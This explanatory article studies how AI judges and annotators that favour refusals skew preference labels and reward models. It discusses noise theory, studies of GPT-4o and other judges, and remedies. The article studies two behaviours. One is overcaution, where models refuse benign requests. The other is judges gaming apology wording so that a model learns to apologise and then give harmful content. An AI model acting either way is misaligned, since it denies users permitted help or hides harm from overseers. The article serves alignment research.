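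| Annotator | Matches on ordinary pairs | Matches where humans prefer the refusal | Matches where humans prefer the answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the refusal | 720 of 900 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 77% |
| Chooses at random | 720 of 900 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 77% |

Both have the same agreement rate and a Youden's J of zero on the refusal pairs. Only the separate recalls show that one always errs in the same direction.

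The direction of the errors matters because of how the reward model learns. Suppose it adds a bonus, d, to the score of every refusal. In an ordinary pair, neither response is a refusal, so d does not appear in r₁ − r₂. The 900 ordinary pairs therefore have no effect on d, however accurate their labels are. Adding 9,000 more would bring both annotators to 79.7% agreement without changing the lean towards refusal.

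With the random labels, refusals win half of their pairs, so the best value of d is zero if the responses are otherwise equal. With the other annotator's labels, refusals win all of them, and the fit keeps improving as d grows. Only a penalty on large scores or the end of training stops d from growing.

Real reward models also take the request as input, so training on human labels could lead them to score refusals higher for harmful requests and answers higher for benign ones. Neither annotator's labels contain that distinction. Training on the random labels mostly fails to produce it, while training on the one-sided labels leads the model to score refusals higher for every request. The one-sided annotator could even have the higher agreement rate, since its overall agreement would be 86% if it matched humans on 90% of ordinary pairs.

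### Random and one-sided errors

Most annotators do better than chance on refusal pairs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) worked out what happens when labels flip at random, but more often in one class than the other. Their theory covers classification with two classes, so it applies to refusal pairs once a team has recoded them into two classes.

Call the flip rate ρ_r when humans prefer the refusal and ρ_a when they prefer the answer. If humans prefer the refusal with probability η, the annotator prefers it with probability

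ρ_a + (1 − ρ_r − ρ_a)η.

This is above one half, so that a model trained on the labels learns to prefer the refusal, when

η > (1/2 − ρ_a) / (1 − ρ_r − ρ_a).

If the two flip rates are equal, the right-hand side is one half, as it would be with no errors. With flip rates of 10% for refusals and 40% for answers, it is 20%, so the model learns to prefer a refusal even when 79% of people would rather have the answer. If ρ_a is above 50%, the model learns to prefer refusals for every request.

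The next table shows these probabilities as the reward gaps that a Bradley-Terry model would learn with unlimited data. A positive gap favours the refusal. Each annotator makes errors on 25% of refusal pairs when humans prefer each side equally often.

| Humans who prefer the refusal | No errors | 25% of both classes flipped | 10% of refusals and 40% of answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −0.85 | −0.20 |
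| 20% | −1.39 | −0.62 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.62 |
| 90% | +2.20 | +0.85 | +1.73 |

Random errors shrink every gap in preference but never reverse it. One-sided errors also push labels towards refusal, which reverses the preference wherever between 20% and 50% of people prefer the refusal. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward model can improve the main model without the right scores, as long as it puts the responses in the right order. One-sided errors can put them in the wrong order.

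More data helps with random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had the wrong label because of simulated noise. The results followed the same trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely, and the paper suggests that extra samples are needed for the noise to average out. *ABC-Align* (2026) argues that errors in AI labels are systematic, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out.

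*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that systematic shifts in its ratings did less damage than random noise. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% under the shifts, compared with 84.3% without noise. The shifts moved ratings along the scale and were unrelated to refusals, so the result doesn't show that a bias towards refusal is harmless. The paper also says that safety scores stayed high under heavy noise, but the lowest score, leaving out fully random labels, was 74.3%, 15 points below the score without noise.

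Natarajan and colleagues' theory is limited here too, because it assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the class. An annotator might wrongly prefer refusals mostly on medical questions, and an average flip rate would hide this. The theory is also mainly about choosing the right class, whereas reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward gap as well as its sign.

### How AI judges treat refusals

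Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, recoded real pairs in this way. He had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on. A trained classifier, about 88% accurate, sorted the refusals into "ethical" ones, which cite harm or morality, and "technical" ones, which cite a limitation such as having no live data. The shares without ties are calculated from his results.

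| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: win / lose / tie | 8% / 51% / 41% | 31% / 50% / 19% | 27% / 58% / 15% |
| Ethical refusals: wins without ties | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals: win / lose / tie | 16% / 46% / 39% | 27% / 59% / 14% | 24% / 66% / 9% |
| Technical refusals: wins without ties | 26% | 31% | 27% |

The jump from 8% to 31% slightly overstates how much more GPT-4o favors ethical refusals than users do, because GPT-4o declares fewer ties. When ties are excluded, ethical refusals win well over twice as often with either AI judge as with users, while technical refusals win only slightly more often. After Pasch controlled for length and other factors, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

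Both judges still preferred the other response most of the time, so training a model on their labels would still discourage ethical refusals, though less strongly than training on users' votes. Pasch doesn't say whether the judges or the users are right, and users may well be wrong when the request is harmful. Movva and colleagues found that Arena users often vote for toxic content over refusals.

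Errors like these would barely change a judge's overall agreement with users. Pasch's classifier found 2,655 ethical refusals, so at most 5.3% of the pairs contain one. If a judge reversed the users' choice in a quarter of those pairs, its overall agreement with users would fall by only 1.3 percentage points.

### An apology in front of the same content

Judges can also react to refusal wording in a response that doesn't refuse anything. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses to safety-related requests. About half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse material, and the rest covered sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Trained annotators had labelled the safer response in each pair.

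In one test, the judges compared a response with a copy that began with an apology. For example, the copy might say that a chatbot can't respond to the request and then give the same ten tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The right verdict is a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the copy with the apology won, minus the share in which it lost.

A second test used pairs from two different models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured the change in that model's win rate. Here are six of the judges, with both scores in percentage points:

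| Judge | Agreement with humans | Apology against its own copy | Apology in real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | +46 | +4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | +76 | +12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 |

According to the paper, an apology can shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. That figure comes from the first test, where the texts are otherwise identical, so even a slight bias can decide every verdict. The 15-point shift in the second test is a better guide to real comparisons and still large enough to change which of two similar models looks safer.

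Agreement with humans was a poor guide to robustness. Command R Plus was barely affected by the apology, but it tied for the lowest agreement of the 11 judges. Changing the order of the responses, however, moved its win rates by 13 points. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but strongly preferred the apology in the first test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that safe responses in human-labelled data often contain apologies, so a judge can agree with humans by looking for "I'm sorry" instead of checking for harm.

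If developers trained a model on labels that favour the language of refusal, it could become less safe by learning to apologise and then give the harmful content anyway. A panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, was much less sensitive to these features than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected it. All 11 judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

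### From labels to the trained model

Movva and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that one-sided labels affect what a reward model learns, although their labels came from people. In the Arena data, refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. The original votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe answers. Correcting the labels on harmful examples improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, with no loss in overall performance. An AI annotator that leans towards refusal could plausibly teach a reward model the opposite preference, but they didn't test that.

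The link between AI-labelled pairs and over-refusal is a reasonable inference from how reward models learn and how judges choose, but it still needs a direct test. Pasch didn't train a model, and Movva and colleagues didn't use AI labels. A direct test would involve training two copies of a model on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and comparing how often each refuses harmful and benign requests.

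Over-refusal also has other causes, so finding it in a model trained on AI labels doesn't prove that the labels caused it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes it partly to wording that harmful and benign requests share. For example, "inject", "drop" and "execute" can signal danger but are ordinary terms in database work. In the paper's experiments, models refused many benign requests when their safety training was combined with about 22,000 general-purpose benign examples. Refusals were much lower with 248 benign examples worded like the harmful ones.

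The choice of pairs can bias preference data even if every label is correct. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs whose rejected response was unsafe, which excluded any pair in which a helpful answer to a benign question was preferred to a needless but safe refusal. The remaining pairs can teach a model to avoid harmful answers, but they include no examples in which refusing was the mistake.

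### Remedies

One approach is to label harmlessness and helpfulness separately. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), the first work on AI feedback, Constitutional AI, trained its reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. A needless refusal can then be preferred for its harmlessness but not for its helpfulness. Bias in the AI labels can still affect the result, because the reward model combines both sets of labels.

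Developers can also use different rewards for different requests. For harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* averages a general reward model's score with GPT-5-mini's rating of how far the response refuses. The rating has five levels, from a direct answer to a refusal that also rejects related safe requests or lectures the user. Since all of these prompts are harmless, GPT-5-mini doesn't have to judge whether a refusal was justified. This only works if someone has correctly separated harmless prompts from harmful ones beforehand.

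Rule-based labelling splits the decision into narrow questions and combines the answers in a fixed way. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly suggest asking judges whether a response contains a particular kind of harm instead of which response is safer. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward data from users' reactions in real conversations, asks a model whether the response refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. The answers can separate a user's annoyance at a correct refusal from a fair complaint. The paper reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b identifies justified refusals effectively with these rules.

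However, rules can themselves introduce one-sided errors. *WildReward*'s prompt groups "sensitive" requests with harmful ones and lists sexual content as an example. A model that refused an ordinary question about sexual health could get credit for a justified refusal.

Reweighting corrects the labels after annotation. In the example with flip rates of 10% and 40%, Natarajan and colleagues' method would give each "refusal preferred" label a weight of 0.35 and each "answer preferred" label a weight of 0.65. That moves the point at which the model starts to prefer refusals from 20% back to 50%. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% corrupted labels.

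The method works only if the two flip rates add up to less than 100%, meaning J is above zero. In the 1,000-pair example, both annotators' flip rates add up to exactly 100%, so reweighting can't correct either one's labels. Natarajan and colleagues say users can tune the weights without knowing the flip rates. For preference data, that tuning should use human labels, because tuning to the annotator's own labels would favour a reward model that copies the errors in them.

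*ABC-Align* also uses trusted outside labels to remove an AI annotator's bias. It reports better results than the comparison methods at every share of trusted labels, with the largest advantage when those labels were scarcest. But the paper cites a proof that, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

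The simplest remedy is to have people relabel the refusal pairs, which may be affordable because there are so few. In the 1,000-pair example, this would take 100 human labels and raise agreement only from 77% to 82%, but it would remove the one-sided annotator's entire lean towards refusal. For Pasch's data, people would need to check at most 2,655 of nearly 50,000 pairs. They should check all of these pairs, not only those in which the AI preferred the refusal.

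The result of relabelling depends on who does it. Arena users vote heavily against refusals, but in HH-RLHF, an older human-labelled dataset, Movva and colleagues found that engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Relabelling by Arena users could therefore replace a bias towards refusal with one towards harmful answers, so reviewers need a written policy on when a model should refuse.
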